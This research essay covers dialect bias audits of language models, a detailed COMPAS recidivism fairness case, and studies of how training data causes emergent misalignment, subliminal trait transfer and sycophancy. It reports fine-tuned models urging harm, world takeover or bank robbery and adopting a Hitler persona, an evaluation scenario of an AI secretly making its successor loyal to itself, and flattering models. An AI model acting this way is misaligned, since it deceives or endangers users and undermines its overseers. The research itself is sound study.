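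Audits of dialect have found larger and more consistent bias. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models texts in African American English or standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked about the people who wrote them. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Their associations with the dialect were more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded in experiments, including those from the 1930s. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing can't explain it.

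In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 tweets in African American English, and a standard English version of each, from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. They calculated effect size as the average difference between the paired ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences, with 0.5 counting as medium. When the models rated each tweet separately, they judged the standard English versions more articulate, with effect sizes of 0.59 to 0.69. The bias grew when they rated the two versions side by side, and DeepSeek-V3's average effect size rose by 52%. An employer who has a model compare candidates directly may therefore get more biased judgements than one who has it rate each candidate alone.

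The problem also occurs in German. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 350 passages in seven German dialects and their standard German translations. All ten associated dialect speakers with negative traits. In decision tests, Llama-3.1 70B consistently gave dialect speakers the jobs that need less education.

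Other tests produced mixed results. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested which dialect six models favored when continuing a text in African American English. Phi-4 chose standard English 59.9% of the time, Gemma-3 chose African American English 63.4% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 was almost evenly split. Haq and Saldías collected more than 24,000 responses from two models and found fewer refusals when the request was in African American English or Singaporean English. The answers were also slightly closer to the reference text, though more negative in tone. These tests measured the help people receive rather than how a model characterizes them, so they don't contradict the others.

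None of these audits can identify the cause of the lower ratings. The training data may have contained too little of a dialect or too many hostile descriptions of its speakers, or the model may have been trained with a reward model that penalises the dialect. Any of these would lower the ratings, so to find the cause an investigator would have to change the training data one part at a time.

### Whether an accurate model can be misaligned

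One objection is that a model which reflects the world accurately is working correctly, and that people who dislike the result should change the world. This is sometimes right, because unequal outputs don't prove that a model is biased. If a disease really is more common in one group and the diagnoses are equally reliable, a model that gave both groups the same risk would harm patients.

But anyone making this objection has to specify which part of the world the model reflects. The scores of 0.6 and 0.4 accurately forecast what the recruiters would do. A sociologist studying recruiters might want that forecast, but a firm looking for staff wants to know who is qualified. The salary estimates raise the same issue. If women do earn about 2% less than men with the same record, a lower estimate may be a good prediction of a woman's next salary. But an employer who uses that estimate to set her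 pay is treating the prediction as a reason to continue the gap.

A rule can also treat people unfairly when the data it uses are accurate. Stinson describes Toronto-area schools that assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then ran short of teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. Every name was correct, so the only sensible fix was to change the rule.

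Models also do not always reflect people's views accurately. In surveys, Germans describe dialect speakers as friendly, but the models that Bui and colleagues tested associated them with unfriendliness. The models may still reflect their training text faithfully, because people may write about dialect speakers more harshly than they describe them in surveys. Even then, an employer would have no reason to judge applicants by the attitudes in that text.

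## A worked case: the COMPAS recidivism scores

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that scores people's risk of committing another crime. It is Boge's example of misalignment that does not come specifically from the loss function. Boge writes that it "inherited racial biases from training on past court decisions" and cites a 2022 paper by the philosopher Justin Biddle. The developer's documents and court records allow a partial check of that explanation.

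### What the tool takes in

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes how a judge used COMPAS scores in sentencing. Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores based on his criminal file and an interview. They rated him at high risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. The judge ruled out probation, citing these scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision.

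Northpointe, the developer, now operates as equivant and treats the calculation as a trade secret, but its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) lists the main inputs to the general score as criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. Race is not among them. The news organisation ProPublica counted 137 questions behind the company's scores, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* explains that most of them measure needs and don't enter the risk score.

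For violent reoffending, the guide gives an equation:

risk = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × education and work problems + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The weights are secret, but each depends on how strongly that item was associated with new violent offences in the developer's data. In one of the guide's examples, a 51-year-old man with a serious history of violence, first arrested at 33, scores 3 out of 10. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would score 8.

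The architecture is therefore a weighted sum, like the job screen's, though perhaps not quite as simple as the guide suggests. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* tries to reconstruct the formula from public records and concludes that age has a nonlinear effect. Northpointe then ranks each total against a norm group of other offenders, so a score of 8 means that someone ranks above about 70% of that group, not that they have an 80% chance of reoffending.

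### Arrests and court decisions

According to the guide, Northpointe built the general score to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. Other documents suggest that in practice this usually meant a new arrest. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* quotes a 2009 Northpointe study that counted fingerprintable arrests that led to a charge and a filing. New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services describes the scale as an estimate of the risk of rearrest. *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010) also used rearrest to test the tool for Broward County, Florida.

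The records are clearer for a separate score that predicts misconduct by people awaiting trial. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) reports that Northpointe developed it using data on 2,831 felony defendants from Kent County, Michigan. The label was whether a defendant missed a court date or was arrested for a new felony.

None of this supports the claim that COMPAS learned from past court decisions, if that means sentences or bail rulings. A model trained on those would copy any tendency of judges to treat Black defendants more harshly than equally risky White ones. A model trained on rearrests would learn whom the police arrest, and would copy the judges' harshness only if that harshness affected later arrests. An investigator would look for bias in the first model by comparing rulings on similar defendants, but would need evidence of crimes from a source other than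 the police to look for bias in the second.

Court decisions do enter in other ways. The inputs include past convictions, and the pretrial score counts jail sentences of more than 30 days. Two of the validation studies listed in the guide used convictions as the outcome. Judges also affect which outcomes a developer can observe. The Kent County sample contained only people who had been released, so it had no information about how people who stayed in jail would have behaved if released.

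Boge may therefore be right that COMPAS inherited bias from its data, but the source he names is probably wrong. Biddle's paper instead mainly argues that people who design such tools have to choose between kinds of error and that these choices reflect their values.

Whether a perfect forecast of reoffending would be useful depends on who is using it. A probation officer deciding how closely to supervise someone might want such a forecast. A judge also has to consider what punishment the crime deserves. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin noted that only some of the purposes of sentencing concern reoffending, and Loomis's own report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Changing the loss function would not make a risk forecast cover the other purposes of sentencing.

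### Two readings of the same records

ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial. It calculated error rates for 7,214 of them. ProPublica defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, not counting traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court hearing. It treated a medium or high score (5 or above) as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

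| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Had a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score, among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among people with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to receive a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that a given score corresponded to about the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups, as the last row suggests.

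*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, September 2016) reanalysed 5,278 of the defendants and largely supported Northpointe's position. Among people with low scores, 29% of White and 35% of Black defendants had a new arrest. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium scores, and 73% and 75% for high ones. The scores were also about equally good at ranking people within each group. When one person with a new arrest and one without were picked at random from the same group, the person with the arrest had the higher score 69% of the time among White defendants and 70% of the time among Black defendants.

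Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had designed the general score for people on probation or parole, not those awaiting trial, and that ProPublica had wrongly turned three levels of risk into a yes-or-no prediction. But when they used ProPublica's cut-off, 42% of Black defendants without a new arrest had a medium or high score, compared with 22% of White ones. Counting only high scores as predictions of reoffending reduced these rates to 14% and 5%. The gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 9, but the ratio between the groups rose from about two to nearly three. Their reanalysis therefore confirms Northpointe's point about the meaning of the scores but does not remove the disparity ProPublica found.

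Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept some people with new arrests whose assessments were too recent for a full two-year follow-up. This made the arrest rates too high, but it should have had little effect on the third and fourth rows of the table, because each of those rows compares only people with the same outcome.

Another of ProPublica's results is less secure. ProPublica calculated that Black defendants were 45% more likely than White ones to receive a medium or high score, even after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests. The adjustment sorted people into only three age bands, although age strongly affects the score. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* argues that, after accounting for the nonlinear effect of age, the score need not depend on race. The difference in error rates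 remains either way, because it is a simple count.

A COMPAS score meant the same thing across races, but not for men and women. Among people rated high risk, ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men and 47.5% of women reoffended within two years. This may be because COMPAS ranks women against other women by default, so a woman can be rated high risk with a lower raw score than a man would need.

### Why the two standards conflict

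In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that ProPublica's finding and Northpointe's reply are connected by simple arithmetic. For any group and any yes-or-no prediction, define

- p, the base rate: the share of the group who have a new arrest
- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool flags as likely to reoffend
- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool fails to flag
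- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of flagged people who have a new arrest

In a group of N people, Np have a new arrest, and the tool correctly flags Np(1 − FNR) of them. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so the number of wrong flags is

Np(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by the N(1 − p) people without a new arrest gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

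Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 30%. In the first group, 500 people have a new arrest and the tool flags 300 of them. Since 60% of its flags are correct, it must flag 500 people in total, including 200 of the 500 without a new arrest, which gives a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, it correctly flags 180 of the 300 people with a new arrest and wrongly flags 120 of the other 700, so the false positive rate is 17%.

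The tool could have the same false positive rate in both groups if one of the other quantities differed. For instance, the first group's false positive rate would also be 17% if its PPV stayed at 0.6 and its FNR rose to 0.74. The tool would then miss about three quarters of the people in that group who are later rearrested, instead of two fifths.

By the same formula, White defendants in Broward County would have had a false positive rate of 27% if they had kept their own base rate but had the same PPV and FNR as Black defendants. The difference in arrest rates therefore accounts for about 17 of the 21 percentage points between the groups' false positive rates. If Black defendants instead had the same PPV and FNR as White defendants, it would account for about 15 points. Either way, most of the gap would remain if the tool had the same PPV and FNR for both groups.

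Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem in 2016, for scores that state a probability. They wanted a score of 0.7, for example, to mean a 70% chance in both groups. They also wanted people with a new arrest to have the same average score in both groups, and people without one to have the same average score in both groups. Call these averages x and y. If the scores are accurate in the first sense, a group's average score must equal its base rate, so

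px + (1 − p)y = p

With base rates of 50% and 30%, this gives two equations:

- 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5
- 0.3x + 0.7y = 0.3

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means the tool must give a score of 1 to everyone who will have a new arrest and 0 to everyone else. Unless the base rates are equal, only perfect prediction meets all three conditions. Chouldechova's result concerns predictions made with a cut-off, but this one doesn't involve a cut-off, so moving the cut-off can't avoid the conflict.

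This differs from a target that one particular architecture cannot express, because no architecture would help here. The same arithmetic applies to a judge who predicts without a computer. In the job screen's terms, even f*, the best possible function, would fall short as long as the inputs left some outcomes uncertain. None of the three gaps would include this shortfall.

Better predictions would reduce the conflict, but a more flexible architecture may not provide them. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that a linear model using only age and the number of past convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward data. A more flexible model did no better. equivant objected that Dressel and Farid had misdescribed the tool's inputs and had no independent sample to check their results. Even so, their experiment suggests that the inputs may limit accuracy more than the weighted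 sum does.

### What biased arrest records could hide

Chouldechova's formula takes the base rates as given and doesn't explain why more Black than White defendants in Broward County had a new arrest. Flores and colleagues write that such differences describe the behaviour of both defendants and the criminal justice system. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how much each contributed. As Stinson notes, there is plenty of evidence that justice systems often discriminate in deciding whom to suspect, charge and convict.

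Biased arrests could make a tool look equally accurate for two groups when it isn't. Suppose that, in the example with base rates of 50% and 30%, the police arrest five sixths of reoffenders in the first group and two thirds in the second. Then 60% of the first group and 45% of the second actually reoffend. Suppose also that, within each group, the police are equally likely to catch reoffenders the tool flagged and those it didn't.

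| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged, out of 1,000 | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged people who have a new arrest | 60% | 60% |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 72% | 90% |
| False positive rate, counting arrests | 40% | 17% |
| False positive rate, counting offences | 35% | 5% |

Flagged people in both groups are equally likely to be arrested again, but those in the group that the police watch more closely are much less likely to commit another offence than those in the other group. An auditor with only arrest records would see the second row and conclude that the tool met Northpointe's standard.

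These numbers are invented, and ProPublica's data can't show whether something similar happened in Broward County. The bias could run the other way for crimes that police solve less often in Black neighbourhoods. It probably also varies by offence. Arrests for drug possession depend heavily on where officers look, as Lum and Isaac's simulation for Oakland illustrated, whereas many arrests for assault begin with a victim's report. The score for violent reoffending may therefore suffer less from this problem. Still, among people rated high risk on that score, Flores and colleagues found that 38% of White and 47% of Black defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. Their statistical tests, however, found no significant racial difference in how the score predicted such arrests.

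An investigator with access to the system could keep the formula's structure and inputs, refit the weights to a different measure of reoffending, and see whose scores changed. Obermeyer and colleagues ran a similar test on the health-care algorithm. Outsiders can't do this for COMPAS because they lack the original training data and the exact calculation. They therefore can't determine how much each input contributes to racial differences in the scores, or how far the developer's choice of label affected the weights.

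Secrecy also makes ordinary mistakes harder to find. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* reports evidence that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed. Loomis's scores came with 21 questions and answers about his record, including a count of 12 previous arrests. He could check those answers, but not how the formula used them. An expert witness for Loomis pointed out that the court didn't know which state's population the tool was comparing him with.

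The Supreme Court of Wisconsin still allowed judges to consider the scores, as long as they did not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat them as decisive in judging whether someone could live safely under supervision. It also required sentencing reports to warn that the calculation is secret, that no study had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin, that some studies had raised concerns about racial disparities, and that the tool needs regular checking as populations change. These warnings may make a judge more cautious, but a judge can't tell from them whether a particular defendant's score is too high or too low.

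Some of the secrecy may be ending. In *Behind-the-Scenes*, equivant presents a revised tool, COMPAS-R Core, and says customers had asked for clear, easy-to-explain weights. Published weights would let a defendant check the arithmetic, but they wouldn't show whether the arrest records were biased.

### Which standard should matter

The main argument for Northpointe's standard is that a judge should be able to interpret a score without knowing the defendant's race. If a 7 meant a higher risk for one group than for another, judges who treated everyone with a 7 alike would be ignoring a real difference in risk. Equalising the false positive rates would usually require a different cut-off for each race, so two people with the same estimated risk could receive different treatment.

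The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that even a perfectly fair prediction can produce unequal error rates. His argument uses coins with known biases. In a simple version, everyone in one room has a coin with a 60% chance of heads, and everyone in another has a coin with a 40% chance. The best prediction is heads for everyone in the first room and tails for everyone in the second. Everyone in the first room whose coin lands tails is then a false positive, and nobody in the second room is. The false positive rates are therefore 100% and 0%, although the predictions are based on each coin's exact chance and treat equal coins equally.

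This is a strong argument against treating every difference in error rates as proof of bias. It applies less well to COMPAS, because the chance of heads is a fact about the coin, whereas the chance of a new arrest depends partly on the police. A difference in error rates can be a reason to investigate the arrests, even if it doesn't show that the predictions were unfair.

The case for ProPublica's standard begins with the people harmed by mistakes. A man who would not have reoffended gains nothing from learning that the scores were equally accurate, on average, for people of all races. If he is Black, he was nearly twice as likely as a White man in the same position to receive a score that could count against him. Someone who thinks unnecessary detention is the worst mistake a court can make will give this fact more weight than someone mainly worried about future victims. Chouldechova's formula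 shows that they are choosing between real harms, but it doesn't establish which harm matters more.

Flores and colleagues add that without a risk score, a judge relies on unaided opinion, which may be more biased and less accurate. They cite decades of research in which statistical predictions did better than professional judgement alone. That is a good reason to compare a court's decisions with and without the tool. Neither the false positive rates nor the meaning of the scores can replace that comparison, because a judge can ignore a score or follow it for some defendants and not others.

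Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Detaining people for crimes they might commit would still be controversial, and defendants would still have trouble understanding and challenging their scores. He argues that the debate's focus on comparing groups has drawn attention away from what the state owes each defendant. He and his co-authors on an earlier textbook regard equal error rates as a meaningful measure, but they treat every such measure as a sign that the wider system may be discriminating, never as a constraint that a tool must satisfy.

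Narayanan's criticism is persuasive about what courts should do, and his use of fairness measures suits an investigation like this one. The unequal error rates in Broward County were a good reason to investigate the tool, but adjusting the cut-offs until the rates matched would have left the arrest records unchanged. It also would not have helped Loomis find out how his 12 arrests affected his score.

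## Examining what a language model's training text teaches it

An investigator who doubts COMPAS knows which records to question, because the developer fitted the score to a particular label. The only label in a language model's pretraining text is the next word. Nobody marks passages as good or bad conduct, and text that changes a model's conduct may not mention conduct at all. The model can therefore learn values that nobody meant to teach it, even when the prediction loss works as intended.

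### How predicting text can shape conduct

A model that predicts text well has to use clues about who wrote it, since a lawyer and a prankster would continue the same opening differently. Fine-tuning then trains the model to write as one character, a helpful assistant, which researchers call a persona. If new training examples fit a different persona better, training may change the assistant's whole character rather than just its answers to requests like those in the examples.

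Suppose 98.9% of the authors in the pretraining text are helpful at everything, 1% are malicious at everything, and 0.1% are malicious only when they write code. A developer fine-tunes the model on code with hidden security flaws. A helpful author writes such code 1% of the time, by mistake, and either kind of malicious author writes it 90% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each author's share by the probability that the author would have written the example, then rescales the shares so they add up to 100%.

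| Kind of author | Before | After one flawed program | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful at everything | 98.9% | 50.0% | 1.1% |
| Malicious at everything | 1.0% | 45.5% | 89.9% |
| Malicious only in code | 0.1% | 4.5% | 9.0% |

Both malicious authors predict the flawed code equally well, so more of it doesn't change the ten-to-one ratio between them. If someone now asks about money or politics, the best prediction is an answer from an author who is malicious at everything, even though the fine-tuning data covered neither subject. A real network adjusts its parameters by gradient descent and keeps no list of authors, so the example shows only that accurate prediction could have this effect. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

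### Portrayals of AI in pretraining text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing about AI in the training text affects how a model acts in the role of an AI. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One version used ordinary text. For another, they filtered out most writing about AI, replacing 9.3% of the web documents. The other two used the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic articles, stories and papers in which AI systems faced a temptation. The AI systems gave in to it in one version's synthetic text and behaved well in the other's.

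The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they are a better test of whether the models apply what they learned to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, before and after the same fine-tuning on conversations and preferences.

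| Pretraining text | Covered scenarios, before | Covered, after | Held-out scenarios, before | Held-out, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 41% | 40% | 39% |
| AI writing filtered out | 31% | 31% | 22% | 26% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 27% | 40% | 19% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 12% | 6% | 10% |

The good examples kept most of their benefit. On covered scenarios, their advantage over ordinary text fell from 36 percentage points to 29 when the prompt called the model an AI assistant, and to between 22 and 26 with other prompts. The advantage of filtering fell from 14 points to between 4 and 10.

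The evidence that bad portrayals do harm is weaker. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time, and so would one that always picked the first option, because the researchers presented every question in both orders. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest order bias of the four, which may explain part of its 45% rate. Adding bad examples made no difference on held-out scenarios, and the model trained with them did better after fine-tuning than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that was trained on more examples of it. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the model chose the misaligned action in 67% to 74% of the scenarios those examples covered, which guessing can't explain. After fine-tuning, the rate was still 47% or 48%.

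Each version was trained only once, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The questions measure which action a model picks from a short list, but it might act differently during a long task.

An inspector could have found the documents about AI with a list of keywords, as the researchers' filter did, but could not have told from reading them how they would affect the model. A novel about a murderous computer, for example, is good material for learning to predict text. After fine-tuning, the model trained on the largest number of negative portrayals of AI did not end up the worst, so an inspector who relied on counting them would have made the wrong prediction.

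### Insecure code and bad advice

Fine-tuning can have a similar effect with far less data. In a study reported in 2025 and later published in Nature, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes wrote about harming people or taking over the world, but a version fine-tuned on secure code did not. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

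The best-known figure for the effect, 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The lower figure is a fairer estimate of how often the model gave misaligned answers.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer produced broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, a model suggested robbing a bank when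 asked for quick ways to make money. The effect also appeared in a reasoning model, o3-mini, when reinforcement learning rewarded it for wrong answers.

A good programmer could have spotted the flaws in the code, and a mechanic could have spotted the bad advice, but neither could have told from the data that the model would recommend bank robbery. The subtly wrong answers, which an inspector would be more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones.

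Mixing in good data can make the problem harder to find. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the original experiment, described fine-tuning a model on recipes that were normal except for the seafood ones, which contained something poisonous. The model gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. An inspector who sampled a few recipes might have seen only good ones, and a tester would have had to think of asking about the sea.

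### Replications and model size

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They compared how versions of each model fine-tuned on insecure and secure code completed 240 neutral sentences. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (the largest) and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both of two training runs, while three others did in one run. Larger models tended to show a larger effect, with a correlation of 0.67.

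Small models also became misaligned when fine-tuned on other data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to the original eight questions were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after fine-tuning on good advice from the same fields.

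The form of the data may explain part of the difference. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presented the same content as either conversation or code, and the code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average. Because the test questions are conversational, a small model may fail to apply what it learned from code when a large one succeeds. The studies also used different tests, so their results can't separate the effect of model size from that of format.

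The misalignment also appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of its eventual skill at writing insecure code after 8 of 40 steps but showed no significant misalignment. The model could evidently learn most of the task without a broad change of character, which suggests that the order in which a network learns things matters as well as how well each persona fits the data. This is consistent with the example of the three authors, where an author who is malicious at everything and one who is malicious only in code fit the training data equally well.

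### Ninety harmless facts

Evans and his colleagues then looked for misalignment from data that, unlike the insecure code, had nothing wrong with it. They wrote roughly 90 questions and answers on matters such as a favourite soup or composer. Each answer was harmless and fitted many people, but together the answers fitted Adolf Hitler. The data never mentioned his name or politics.

After fine-tuning on these answers, a GPT model said its name was Adolf Hitler and correctly named Hitler's mother. It also expressed his political views, including a wish to expand Germany's territory. Evans gave Qureshi no figures for how often this happened, so the interview is better evidence that the effect exists than of how strong it is. Evans said similar data about US presidents had the same effect, even for early presidents who appear much less often in pretraining text.

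A few facts can be enough to identify someone. If each answer fits one person in ten, and the answers are independent, nine answers together fit only one person in a billion. A filter that judges each example separately would pass all 90 examples. Someone reading them together might recognise Hitler, but would probably not recognise a more obscure figure whom the model knew from pretraining. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related case in which fine-tuning on outdated bird names led a model to answer as though it were living in the 19th century.

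### Whether the model infers an author

Evans's leading explanation for these results, which resembles the example with three authors, is that fine-tuning changes the model's picture of the assistant it is playing, and that a generally malicious character is more familiar from pretraining than one who is malicious only in code.

After reinforcement learning that rewarded insecure code, a version of o3-mini sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in its reasoning. Wang and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to separate GPT-4o's internal activity into many features. One feature, which they named the toxic persona, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

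Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four open models. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3, the largest of them, made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. They then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most, and many of these were about villains, domination and manipulation. The models' pretraining data are not public, so the search shows what the features respond to but not where they came from.

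Fine-tuning on the web documents themselves did not reliably cause misalignment, which suggests that harmful characters in web text are not enough to cause it. When the documents were lightly edited into answers, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, and a third of that model's answers were incoherent. With new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the same documents, the rate reached 10.4%, and most answers made sense. Pairs based on random documents produced a rate of 4.0% in the same model. The subject matter therefore contributed, but so did either the question-and-answer format or the way language models write. Wang and colleagues also found weaker effects from human-written data.

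The persona account also predicts that training on the same bad behaviour should cause less misalignment if the model has an innocent explanation for it. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which adding such an explanation to the training data cut misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a related Anthropic result in which a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks became broadly misaligned unless earlier training documents had broken the association between cheating and bad character. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested whether cheating learned in a role spreads further when that role is closer to the model's usual one. It spread much further when researchers had first trained the model to respond in the role of a competitor much as it normally would. A measure of how narrowly the cheating stayed confined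 to the role fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model simply becomes an evil character. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the network's internal representation of each test question was from the average for the training data. The farther a question was from that average, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern. The internal changes caused by fine-tuning also differed between datasets. Removing a direction associated with misalignment from a model trained on bad medical advice cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the corresponding direction from a model trained on insecure code raised its rate to 15.3%.

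These results are strong evidence against a single villainous persona that replaces the assistant in every context. They do not rule out a persona that appears more often in some contexts than in others, as it did with the seafood recipes. The example with three authors could include such characters, but it would then require an estimate of how common each one is in pretraining text, which nobody knows.

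*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues for another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the alignment that earlier training added. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since models that began better aligned tended to deteriorate more. But Wang and colleagues got similar misalignment from supervised fine-tuning of a GPT-4o version that had never had safety training, and so had less alignment to erode. Erosion also can't easily explain why training on harmless facts about soup and music would lead a model to express Hitler's opinions. It may contribute to some cases of emergent misalignment, but the result from the 90 facts is much easier to explain if the model infers who would have given those answers.

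### Traits passed on through numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, which doesn't seem to depend on clues a reader could recognise. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except properly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the lists. The student then named that animal as its favourite more often. According to Evans, subliminal learning works best when the teacher and student descend from the same base model.

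A model with two parameters, u and v, shows why a shared starting point could matter. Its output on number tasks is u + v, and its fondness for owls is u. Teacher and student both start with u and v at 0. Making the teacher fond of owls raises its u to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student trains only on that number output. Gradient descent moves both its parameters equally, so they end at 0.5 each, and the student becomes half as fond of owls as the teacher. If the student's fondness for owls depended on a third parameter instead, training on the same numbers would not have changed it. In a large network, the starting parameters largely determine which outputs change together.

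*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes what may happen in real networks. Its experiments shifted a teacher model's internal activity in a fixed direction and trained student models on the resulting text. The students' internal activity moved in the same direction, even when the teacher's trait didn't appear in their answers.

The effect is fragile, though. Nief, Fu and colleagues studied it in open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the network and leaves the original weights fixed. The effect depended heavily on the add-on's size, called its rank. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, while the preference for dolphins didn't transfer at all. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead,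 and they found no effect in Llama 3.1.

The effect also depended on the prompt. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same standard introduction as the training, but in only 12.9% when the test had no introduction. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. This is convincing for the open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models. The fine-tuning method for those models is not public, so we don't know whether LoRA explains the effect there.

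No inspector could have found any reference to owls by reading the numbers. Records of where the data came from would have been more useful, because an inspector could then have tested the teacher model. This matters in practice because developers often train cheaper models on the output of larger ones.

### Raters who prefer agreement

Human ratings can also teach a model a pattern that is not apparent in any individual rating. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters were more likely to choose responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training a model against the resulting reward model sometimes made it less truthful and more agreeable. This tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become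 too flattering. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier work by Perez and colleagues, who found that sycophancy tended to increase with model size.

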